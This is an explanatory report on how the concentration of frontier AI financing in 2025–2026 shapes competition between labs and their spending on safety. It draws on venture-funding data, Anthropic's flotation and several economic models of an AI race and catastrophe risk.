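# How concentrated AI financing affects the race between labs and their spending on safety

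## How frontier AI is financed and how concentrated the money is

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. These models need enormous computing power, and labs must pay for much of it long before customers cover the cost, so outside money matters more to frontier AI than to most of the software business. A fairly small set of investment funds, cloud companies and chip makers supplies much of that money, and a handful of companies receives most private investment in AI.

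People who worry about AI safety make three claims about concentrated financing. The first is that it speeds up the race between labs, because a lab with rich backers gains from beating its rivals and so chooses more speed and less safety than it would if it had none. The second is that it narrows research, because a few investors fund a few companies that all work in roughly the same way. The third is more hopeful: if only a few funders matter, each could make a safety measure a condition of its money, and a reformer would have only a few people to persuade.

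### Where a lab's money comes from

A young company usually raises money in rounds. In each round it sells new shares to investors, and the price per share implies a value for the whole company, either before the new cash arrives (the pre-money valuation) or after it (post-money). The investors' combined stake is the money raised divided by the post-money valuation. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, so the investors got 65/965, or about 6.7 percent of the company. Three months earlier the pre-money valuation had been $350 billion, and at that price the same $65 billion would have bought 65/415, or 15.7 percent. Rising valuations let a lab raise sums that no private company had raised before while selling only a small share of the company.

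These valuations come from *Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), a quarterly review of American venture capital by the data company PitchBook and the industry's trade association. *Venture Monitor* cautions that a post-money valuation reflects the highest price paid in a round. Some investors pay less, so the buyers' actual stake in Anthropic was probably somewhat above 6.7 percent. It also cautions that large rounds often include money committed earlier, as was the case for $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion.

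Several kinds of investor buy the shares. A venture capital fund buys stakes in young private companies and must return the proceeds within about ten years. Its money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, which promise a sum and leave the choice of companies to the venture firm. Hedge funds, mutual funds and state investment funds join the later and larger rounds. Strategic investors are companies that also do business with the lab, usually by selling it chips or cloud computing. In Anthropic's $65 billion round, Google led a portion of $10 billion and Amazon one of $5 billion, according to Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. The two portions add up to exactly the $15 billion of older promises, so they are probably the same money. Huxiu also puts the chip maker Nvidia's purchases of shares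 in AI companies at more than $40 billion for the first four months of 2026. Part of the money from strategic investors returns to them as payment for chips or computing time, sometimes under multi-year contracts.

A company can also borrow, giving the lender interest and repayment instead of ownership. Stanford and colleagues found that American venture-backed companies borrowed $64.7 billion in the first half of 2026 through only 280 loans. One refinancing by SpaceX, the rocket company that bought xAI early in the year, made up $20 billion of that. The specialised cloud companies that rent out AI chips rely more on convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for shares.

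Finally, a company can sell shares to the public on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO), also called a flotation. After that, anyone can buy shares, and early investors have a market where they can sell theirs.

### Three kinds of concentration

"Concentrated" can mean that a few companies receive most of the money, that a few parties supply it, or that a few parties control it by deciding where it goes or what a lab does with it. The racing claim is mostly about who receives the money. The claim about safety conditions depends on concentrated control, which a market could lack even if a few companies received almost all the money. The claim about narrow research depends on both who receives the money and who picks the recipients.

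The concentration of recipients, suppliers and control can change separately. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the number of companies that raised at least $1 billion in a round rose from 14 to 27, so the money reached more recipients. But the number of suppliers may not have grown as much, since Nvidia, by Huxiu's account, invested in almost every new lab and AI cloud company. In Anthropic's flotation in November, by contrast, a single company raised about $81 billion from far more buyers than any private round admits. Control can also be more concentrated than supply. In an ordinary venture fund, some of the money may come from a pension fund for a hundred thousand teachers, but a few partners at the venture firm choose which companies get it.

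### The figures for 2025 and 2026

*Venture Monitor*, from the trade association NVCA (2026), puts American venture investment in 2025 at $320 billion, with 65.4 percent going to AI companies, up from 50.9 percent the year before. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), a news report on PitchBook's data, puts the worldwide total at $512 billion, with more than half going to AI.

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion, xAI $20 billion and the driverless-car company Waymo $16 billion. The data company Crunchbase put worldwide venture funding for the quarter at $300 billion. AlgeriaTech's *What the Crunchbase numbers actually show* gives the four companies' share as 65 percent, though the rounded figures here give 63 percent. Without Waymo, which is not a frontier lab, the other three took about 57 percent of venture funding across all industries. Stanford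 and colleagues reported in their first-quarter edition that five deals, those four plus one for the data software company Databricks, made up 73.2 percent of the United States total of $267.2 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic together raised roughly two fifths of world venture investment in the first half of the year. Huxiu puts their share at 43 percent. Its article presents a world total as an American one and makes SpaceX's flotation about ten times too small, but the 43 percent is reasonably well supported. The two labs raised about $217 billion in those six months. The accounting network KPMG (2026), which has a higher world total than Crunchbase, counted $560.4 billion in all, which makes the labs' share 39 percent.

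American venture rounds below $100 million raised almost as much money in the first half of 2026 as in an average half of 2025, though their share of the total fell sharply. They raised $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while their 33.1 percent share of the 2025 total comes to about $106 billion, or $53 billion per half-year. Their share had already fallen from 43.8 percent in 2024, and it dropped to 12.5 percent in the first half of 2026, mostly because larger rounds grew. *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025) suggests why this growth took little from smaller rounds: much of the capital in the four largest deals of 2025 came from big technology companies, which would probably not have spent it on other start-ups. The smaller rounds include many AI companies, so this comparison can't settle whether unfashionable ideas lost funding.

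The supply of venture capital has also become more concentrated, and over a longer period. Funds of $500 million or more held 58.7 percent of uninvested venture capital (money that limited partners have promised but companies have not yet received) in the United States in 2025, up from 39.9 percent a decade earlier, according to the summary of Stanford's note. The body of the note gives the 2025 share as 54.8 percent. Funds of that size were only 6.1 percent of the funds that had closed since 2018. New commitments are even more concentrated. In the first half of 2026, Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital raised $34.8 billion, or 48.1 percent of all new money for American venture funds. First-time funds raised $3.4 billion.

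Corporate investors took part in rounds that made up 82.6 percent of American venture funding in the first half of 2026, according to Stanford and colleagues. This much-quoted figure counts the full value of each round, including other investors' money. For example, it includes all $65 billion of Anthropic's round because Google and Amazon joined, although the two led portions worth only $15 billion. A similar PitchBook figure for AI deals, 87.9 percent, therefore doesn't support Huxiu's claim that corporations are the largest funders of AI. Corporate investors joined only 21.1 percent of venture deals in the half-year, the lowest share in a decade, but those deals included the largest ones.

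International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that, by Crunchbase's count, world venture investment fell by about 25 percent to $159 billion in the third quarter, and 64 percent of it went to AI. A record 27 companies raised billion-dollar rounds, but together they took only about a third of the total, compared with more than 60 percent for just four companies in the first quarter. The two largest rounds by this count, $5 billion each, went to Databricks and Safe Superintelligence, one of several young labs that have raised large sums. Half of the quarter's money went to companies that started in 2022 or later.

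Some of this spread is real, but some reflects the timing of funding rounds. The leading labs raise very large rounds a few months apart, so funding looks dispersed in any quarter when none of them closes one. According to data from the research company CB Insights, reported in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Together, that was still about a third of venture funding worldwide.

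### Why the totals differ

Crunchbase, PitchBook, KPMG and CB Insights publish substantially different venture capital totals for the same months. For the third quarter, Crunchbase reported $159 billion, KPMG $170.9 billion (according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026) and CB Insights $187.2 billion.

The providers' totals differ partly because they define venture deals differently. CB Insights counted $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club, which most people would not consider a start-up. They also date and split rounds differently. CB Insights lists $10 billion for OpenAI in the third quarter, while Crunchbase lists no round larger than $5 billion. If Crunchbase left out both items, they explain about $12 billion of the $28 billion gap between the two totals. The two providers count nearly the same amount of AI funding ($102 billion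 and $103 billion), but AI's share is 64 percent in Crunchbase's data and 55 percent in CB Insights' data, mostly because CB Insights counts more non-AI funding. PitchBook leaves out pure loans but includes deals that mix shares and debt.

Totals also change after publication, as late reports come in. In April, KPMG (2026) put the world total for the first quarter at $330.9 billion, but subtracting the second quarter from the half-year total in its July figures gives about $333 billion. The providers are also not fully independent. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) gives the same American total as PitchBook, $267.2 billion, which suggests that they share a database, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

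The most common mistake is to mix US and world figures. AI's 86 percent share of US venture funding in the first half of 2026 can't be compared with its 64 percent share of world funding in the third quarter to show a decline, because the leading labs are American and make up more of the US total. Over the first nine months, AI took 82.7 percent of the $515.8 billion in US venture funding, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). If the first-half figures were not revised, subtracting them shows that AI's US share did fall in the third quarter, to roughly 69 percent, which is about its 2025 level.

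| Venture investment in 2026, $ billion | World, Crunchbase | World, KPMG | World, CB Insights | US, PitchBook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 300 | 330.9 | about 291 | 267.2 |
| Second quarter | about 212 | 227.4 | about 220 | about 146 |
| Third quarter | 159 | 170.9 | 187.2 | about 103 |
| Nine months, as published | 679 | – | 698.3 | 515.8 |
| Reported by | AlgeriaTech, International Business Times, Huxiu | KPMG, Financial News | Kommersant | Stanford and colleagues, Dominguez |

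The entries marked "about" come from subtracting published figures or applying the stated percentage changes. Because of revisions, the quarters don't always add up to the nine-month total.

### What venture figures leave out

Two of the five labs named at the start, Google DeepMind and Meta, hardly appear in these figures because they don't raise venture rounds. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and funds it from its own resources, and Meta does the same for the models it builds in-house. xAI left the venture data when SpaceX bought it. A table of venture deals can therefore show OpenAI and Anthropic far ahead of rivals that are spending just as freely.

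The parents' planned capital spending for 2026, which covers data centres, chips and other lasting equipment, is about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta (Fortune, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, October 2026). That totals up to $740 billion, against about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). Venture investors worldwide put $679 billion into companies of every kind in the first nine months of 2026. The four companies' plans average about $185 billion a quarter, more than Crunchbase's total for venture investment in the third quarter.

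Not all of this spending is for AI. Adding it to the venture figures would also count the same dollar two or three times, because a lab raises money from a cloud company, then pays that company for computing, and the company uses the proceeds to build data centres. The comparison does show that the largest single suppliers of money for AI are a few companies that also sell to the labs or compete with them. These companies have less cash to spare than they did a year ago. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more on operations and investment than they take in, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026).

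### The autumn of 2026 and Anthropic's flotation

Doubts about whether this spending would pay off reached the stock market in the autumn. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*). Investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026). Chip makers did worse, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). Another drop on December 4 left the Nasdaq slightly below its November 5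 level.

Anthropic went public on November 19, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, in the largest IPO on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The article also reported that the shares rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Those figures imply that buyers got about 5.4 percent of the company, a smaller share than investors got in the spring's private round, for more money. The $81 billion is about half of what start-ups worldwide raised from venture investors in the third quarter. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45 percent above it by December 4, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). Such swings are fairly common. Stanford and colleagues found that only three of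 the ten largest earlier IPOs of American technology companies showed a gain after a year.

So a nervous market did not shut out a leading lab, but a listing does change who supplies the money. A private lab chooses its investors, and a few dozen funds and corporations can fill a round, whereas anyone can buy shares in a listed lab, including savers with no interest in AI. Index funds buy automatically, because they hold every company in an index in proportion to its value. In the same *Venture Monitor*, Ginger Chambless of the bank J.P. Morgan notes that recent rule changes let newly listed companies into the indexes sooner. A listing therefore draws money from more investors, but it doesn't necessarily spread control, since share classes and votes decide how much say the new owners get.

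Going public lets early investors sell their shares, but only after their lockup agreements expire. Venture funds can pay cash back to their limited partners only once they sell, and the partners may then put some of it into new funds. Stanford and colleagues expect money to keep flowing to the largest venture firms until that happens.

Going public also changes what it costs a company to raise money. A private company's valuation stands until its next funding round, and in 2026 most new rounds raised it. A listed company sells new shares at or near the current market price. If that price falls by a quarter, as chip share prices did in the autumn, the company has to issue a third more shares to raise the same amount.

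Anthropic's listing will also distort the statistics. PitchBook treats a listing as an exit from the venture market, so its venture totals will leave out whatever Anthropic raises from now on. The figures for 2027 may therefore look much less concentrated even if the same few labs raise as much as before. OpenAI will probably stay in the totals for longer because it has put off its own listing until 2027, according to Huxiu.

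## Whether fewer and richer labs race faster

Concentrated financing limits how many labs can afford to compete and gives each of them more to spend. These effects need separate treatment because they can change the speed of the race in opposite directions. Three rich labs have fewer rivals to fear than ten poor ones, but each can move much faster. Most economic models of the AI race vary the number of labs and include little about how much money each one has.

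### A toy contest

A toy example illustrates why the number of rivals could matter. Suppose n labs each choose a speed x. A lab's chance of winning is its speed divided by the sum of all speeds. A win ends in disaster with probability ax, where a is the probability of disaster that each unit of speed adds. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and every other outcome is worth 0.

Now suppose that all the labs run at the same speed and one of them considers going 1 percent faster. Its chance of winning rises by (n − 1)/n percent, and the chance that a win is safe falls by ax/(1 − ax) percent. The lab has no reason to change its speed only if these two percentages are equal:

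ax/(1 − ax) = (n − 1)/n, and therefore ax = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

In this contest, the disaster risk is 33 percent with two labs, 40 percent with three and 44 percent with five, and it approaches 50 percent as more labs join. The third lab adds more risk than the fourth and fifth combined.

The resulting risk does not depend on a, the danger per unit of speed. If funders pay for safety work that halves a, every lab doubles its speed and the risk stays the same.

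The toy model is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts. It includes no penalty for delay, so a lab without rivals would move very slowly forever, at almost no risk, whereas a real monopolist has to pay for chips and win customers. It also leaves out budgets and sets no maximum speed. With a maximum speed, safety work could lower the risk, because labs couldn't speed up enough to cancel its benefit. Finally, the model assumes that all labs are identical, choose only once, and consider a disaster no worse than a rival winning safely.

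The toy model avoids one common exaggeration. In the simplest race models, the lab that spends more on capability is certain to win, so a tiny cut in safety can move a lab from losing to winning, and each lab undercuts the other until little safety remains. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* treats this sudden jump as unrealistic and works out what changes without it.

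### The original race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gave this literature its basic model, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends it. In the model, each team has a capability, which depends on its talent and money, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is capability minus safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. Teams also differ in "enmity", e, which measures how much they mind losing. A team that values its own safe win at 1 values a rival's safe win at 1 − e.

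The toy contest assumes full enmity (e = 1). Halving e to 0.5 lowers the disaster risk from 33 to 20 percent with two labs and from 40 to 25 percent with three.

The 2016 model also shows the effect of the size of the leader's lead, which the toy model obscures. If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ and picks safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays back as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1), the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken equals its lead.

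The leading team tends to have a smaller lead when there are more teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With full enmity, the average disaster risk is then 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five. Risk rises with the number of teams, as in the toy model, but it is about twice as high here, which is a good reason to ignore the risk levels in both models.

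The effect of financing therefore depends on how money is distributed among the leading labs as well as on how many there are. Funding that puts one lab far ahead gives it room to be careful, but it loses that room if even one or two rivals raise enough to keep level. OpenAI and Anthropic seem closer to the second situation, since their fundraising in 2026 has been on a similar scale.

### When more rivals make labs more careful

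Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, uses nearly the same contest as the toy model, but there two rivals can be the worst case and further rivals reduce the danger. Every player ends up with a usable technology, and the most reckless player's choice alone determines the chance of catastrophe. Being more careful than that player lowers a player's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the players end up equally reckless. How reckless they are depends on whoever values winning most.

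Polborn's players, unlike the toy's, lose more from a catastrophe than from defeat. When many compete, a small increase in speed is less likely to decide who wins, but the catastrophe is as bad as before. If risk rises in proportion to speed, Polborn's equilibrium condition gives these disaster risks in the safest equilibrium:

| Value of winning compared with the harm of catastrophe | Two labs | Three labs | Five labs |
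|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 9.1% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Equal | 14.3% | 14.3% | 11.8% |
| Ten times as large | 29.4% | 33.9% | 34.8% |
| Far larger (the toy contest) | 33.3% | 40.0% | 44.4% |

The bottom row reproduces the toy exactly. So the disagreement over numbers comes down to what labs fear. If they dread a catastrophe more than they want to win, a third rival makes the race slightly safer, and if they mostly want to win, it makes the race more dangerous. (Everyone going flat out is also always an equilibrium in Polborn's model, whatever the number of players.)

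Nobody has measured this ratio for a real lab. Investors may push it up, because a shareholder can lose no more money than the shares are worth, even if an accident costs the public a hundred times more. For any catastrophe short of the very worst, an investor therefore has more to gain from winning than to lose from harm. Founders who talk about extinction may weigh winning against harm quite differently from the funds that back them.

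### More money for each lab

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats the number of firms and each firm's funding as separate quantities. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI.

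Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom if it arrives. Giving each firm more money also always brings AGI sooner. Below a critical number of firms, the extra money lowers the risk at arrival because firms put some of it into safety, but above that number it raises the risk.

Beyond the critical number, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for the firms themselves, but they still race. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Harris is the policy school where two of the three authors work. Extra money mostly helps a firm in that position keep up with the others.

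Under these assumptions, concentrated capital could be safer than dispersed capital. A few well-funded firms may be below the critical number, where having fewer firms and having richer ones both reduce the risk when the technology arrives. Dziuda derives a similar policy from the model, which is to limit the number of competitors and then support them so that they can afford safety as well as new capability.

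The model is hard to apply to the 2026 market for two reasons. First, the critical number of labs depends on the size of the prize and the danger, so a funder can't use the model to determine whether three or five real labs are too many. Second, the fragmentation result assumes that a fixed pool of money is divided among the labs, whereas the record rounds of 2025 and 2026 seem to have added more money to the market than they took from smaller companies. A more realistic comparison is between a few rich labs and the same labs with less money. In the model, more money always brings earlier arrival in that case, but it lowers risk only if there are few enough labs.

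### Gan's calculation of racing speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies how much competition speeds up labs. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety knowledge accumulates each month and makes every later stage less dangerous, so delay usually lowers the total risk.

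A lab slows down until another month of delay would reduce the danger too little to justify the wait. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent, the assumed monthly discount rate. A racing lab delays only if the month cuts hazard by at least 8.3 percent. A catastrophe would wipe out all three labs' stakes, but each lab counts only its own, which triples the required cut to 0.75 percent. The other 7.5 points arise because a month's delay gives rivals a better chance at the prize.

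| Case in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, early arrival half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to arrival | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

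The row for three racing labs is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He assumed that labs put half their computing power into research, then adjusted the importance of early arrival until racing labs in the model chose that share. At the fitted value, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The model then produces the other rows. Neither the 18 months nor the 69 months is a measurement, since the first is assumed and the second is calculated from it.

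The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction to 6 percent under the common rule. If labs first count all the danger they create, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. With a starting probability of 25 percent instead of 75, that average is 44 percent, so in that case the shared danger matters more than the contest.

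If the starting probability is below about 11.8 percent, labs never choose the assumed research share, whatever value is set for the importance of early arrival. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Those answers don't assume a fast takeoff, so they should be lower than answers that do.

Gan gives every added lab its own computing power, so the model compares larger and smaller numbers of equally rich labs. In the main version, the industry's total danger also stays the same however many labs there are, as long as they all devote the same share to research. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down when others join, but total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, in the cases Gan calculated.

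In the NBER model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a rich firm can buy safety, but in Gan's model, safety knowledge depends mostly on how much time has passed. Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns to it. If Gan is right about this, a lab that arrives a year early can't make up for the lost year of learning by spending more, and richer labs are dangerous mainly because they arrive early.

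Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger from everyone's models, including its own. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out. Publication also reaches foreign rivals, an effect the model omits. Investors who pay for an exclusive lead would presumably object to immediate publication.

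### Whether a shared danger holds labs back

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing capability research so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival labs voiced support. Two recent models differ on whether a lab would hold back out of self-interest.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when labs deploy. In a simplified version of the model, a lab that deploys first gets a prize V with probability 1 − p and suffers a catastrophic loss D with probability p. If it waits, its rival deploys, and the lab gets a small consolation S with probability 1 − p and the same loss D with probability p. Because the expected loss pD is the same either way, the lab decides by weighing V against S and the cost of deploying. Labs may then deploy even when their expected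 result is negative, which Tan calls the "suicide region". A larger D expands this region because it makes the expected result negative for more deployments without deterring any of them.

D cancels only if the rival will deploy anyway and just as dangerously. If waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe, the two losses differ and D no longer cancels. Tan acknowledges a contrary result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they model labs that have not yet started to race.

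In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety advances at its own steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is beyond the level that safety has reached, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race and 5 percent if they advance only as fast as safety does, which is called pacing. If the danger while racing is constant, pacing is worth more to both firms once the chance of disaster exceeds 5 percent a year, but they won't necessarily do it. Fudenberg and Koh find that the only equilibrium is racing when the danger is low and pacing when it is high, while both are equilibria in a middle range. In that range, each firm races if it expects the other to race and holds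 back otherwise. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing would be better whatever the other firm did, and the forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also rejects that comparison.

Fudenberg and Koh don't vary the firms' funding, but their model suggests how it might affect the race. If money lets firms race faster, so that profits grow by 15 percent a year instead of 10, while safety moves no faster, the chance of disaster has to exceed 10 percent a year before firms do better by holding back. But faster racing also gets further ahead of safety, and the added danger gives firms more reason to hold back. Money that speeds up safety research favours pacing, although even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out the racing equilibrium.

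Secrecy makes restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm whose capabilities stay hidden until deployment can build up a lead before its rival responds, and a longer lag makes cheating on mutual restraint more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse, that teams take more risk when they know more about each other. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up. Real labs are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms because they release models every few months and watch each other closely.

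### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The heads of six companies joined President Trump on September 29, 2026, to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are racing to develop frontier models, and the sixth company, the chip maker Nvidia, is a major funder. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

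The accord has four layers. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its own models, an internal team checks that those controls work, an independent outsider audits or evaluates them, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

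In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. It could lower the risk by making labs do more safety work, but they would respond by going faster, which would undo part of the reduction. If audits pushed every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the improvement.

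A promise by one lab to go slower would also achieve little in this model. If one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, the others slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs. Anthropic's delay of a training run in November 2026 is an example of a single lab holding back.

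Gan leaves out what audits reveal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes cheating attractive, so outside auditors could make restraint easier if rivals learned what the auditors found. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so it misses most of that benefit.

### An experiment on falling behind

Evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2 but could lose all earnings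 from the game in a "setback". The probability of a setback was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers recruited 471 people. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 56 percent of the time in each of the other two groups.

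Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, and people's general taste for gambling didn't predict their choices. The results about rivals come from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to pick up chance patterns.

The clearest of these is imitation. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival had done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance to roughly 70 percent.

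The result in the title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, trailing by one step raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent (p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Without an adjustment for the participant's first choice, the effect was smaller and missed the threshold (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor the participant's position in the race (p = 0.064) reached the threshold.

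The experiment's results are real measurements, unlike the percentages in the models, but they apply only loosely to firms. Participants played for about £2 over twenty minutes, without the boards, lawyers and investors involved in a lab's decisions. The setback hit only the winner, whereas in the models a disaster hits everyone. Every participant also faced one rival with the same resources, so the experiment did not vary the number of rivals or their resources, which are the two things that concentrated capital changes.

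At most, it is plausible that money that lets one lab cut corners could lead others to do the same. How much that matters depends on whose carelessness is dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety counts, so a lagging lab that takes desperate risks does no harm if it loses, whereas in Polborn's model the most reckless player endangers everyone.

### Whether speed and safety share a budget

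Most of these models assume that a lab must give up some safety to move faster. The assumption has some support, since the same chips can train a stronger model or test an existing one. But labs also use chips to serve customers. In Gan's baseline, half the computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, so a lab could do five times as much safety work without slowing its research if it cut the customers' share to 25 percent.

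A lab that slowed down for safety would lose revenue, and investors would notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on insuring frontier AI, observes that start-ups that fail to grow as promised can stall and lose their backers. A lab that depends on its next funding round may therefore have to trade safety against growth. A richer lab can tolerate slower growth for longer, if its investors let it.

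Some safety work also helps sell the product, because customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, so that work doesn't need protection from the race. Work on dangers that no customer has met yet is more vulnerable to it. So is any test that delays a release, because even a lab with unlimited money can lose its lead while it waits. Gan assumes the split of 50, 5 and 45 percent and, in a separate paper, studies how labs divide their computing power.

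### Whether the first to arrive takes most of the prize

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list several reasons why an early lead might last. Users' questions and corrections help to improve the model, a lab with better AI can use it to develop the next version faster, and customers find it hard to leave a system that has learned their habits. In their model, a larger advantage for the first mover makes premature deployment more likely. Premature deployment is also more likely when the competing technologies are similar. A firm whose own system is safe then faces a rival whose system is probably safe too, so entering early takes more business from that rival. Investors could therefore speed up the race if they push labs towards the same methods.

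The market so far doesn't look like winner-takes-all. OpenAI's ChatGPT had an early lead, yet Anthropic made a record flotation in November. If labs expect second place to be worth a lot, they have less reason to rush. In the toy contest with three labs, the disaster risk falls from 40 to 25 percent if each lab values a rival's safe win half as much as its own. An investor with stakes in several labs already values their wins in a similar way.

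In these models, however, the prize goes to the first lab whose AI is good enough to take over research, and chatbot sales may be a poor guide to that. Tan assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing, while Gan assumes that a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time. Neither assumption comes from data, yet halving the importance of early arrival in Gan's model lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.

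### Whether funders can create new racers

The argument that concentrated capital limits the number of labs in the race assumes that funders can't or won't fund more labs. But in the third quarter of 2026, half of all venture money went to young companies.

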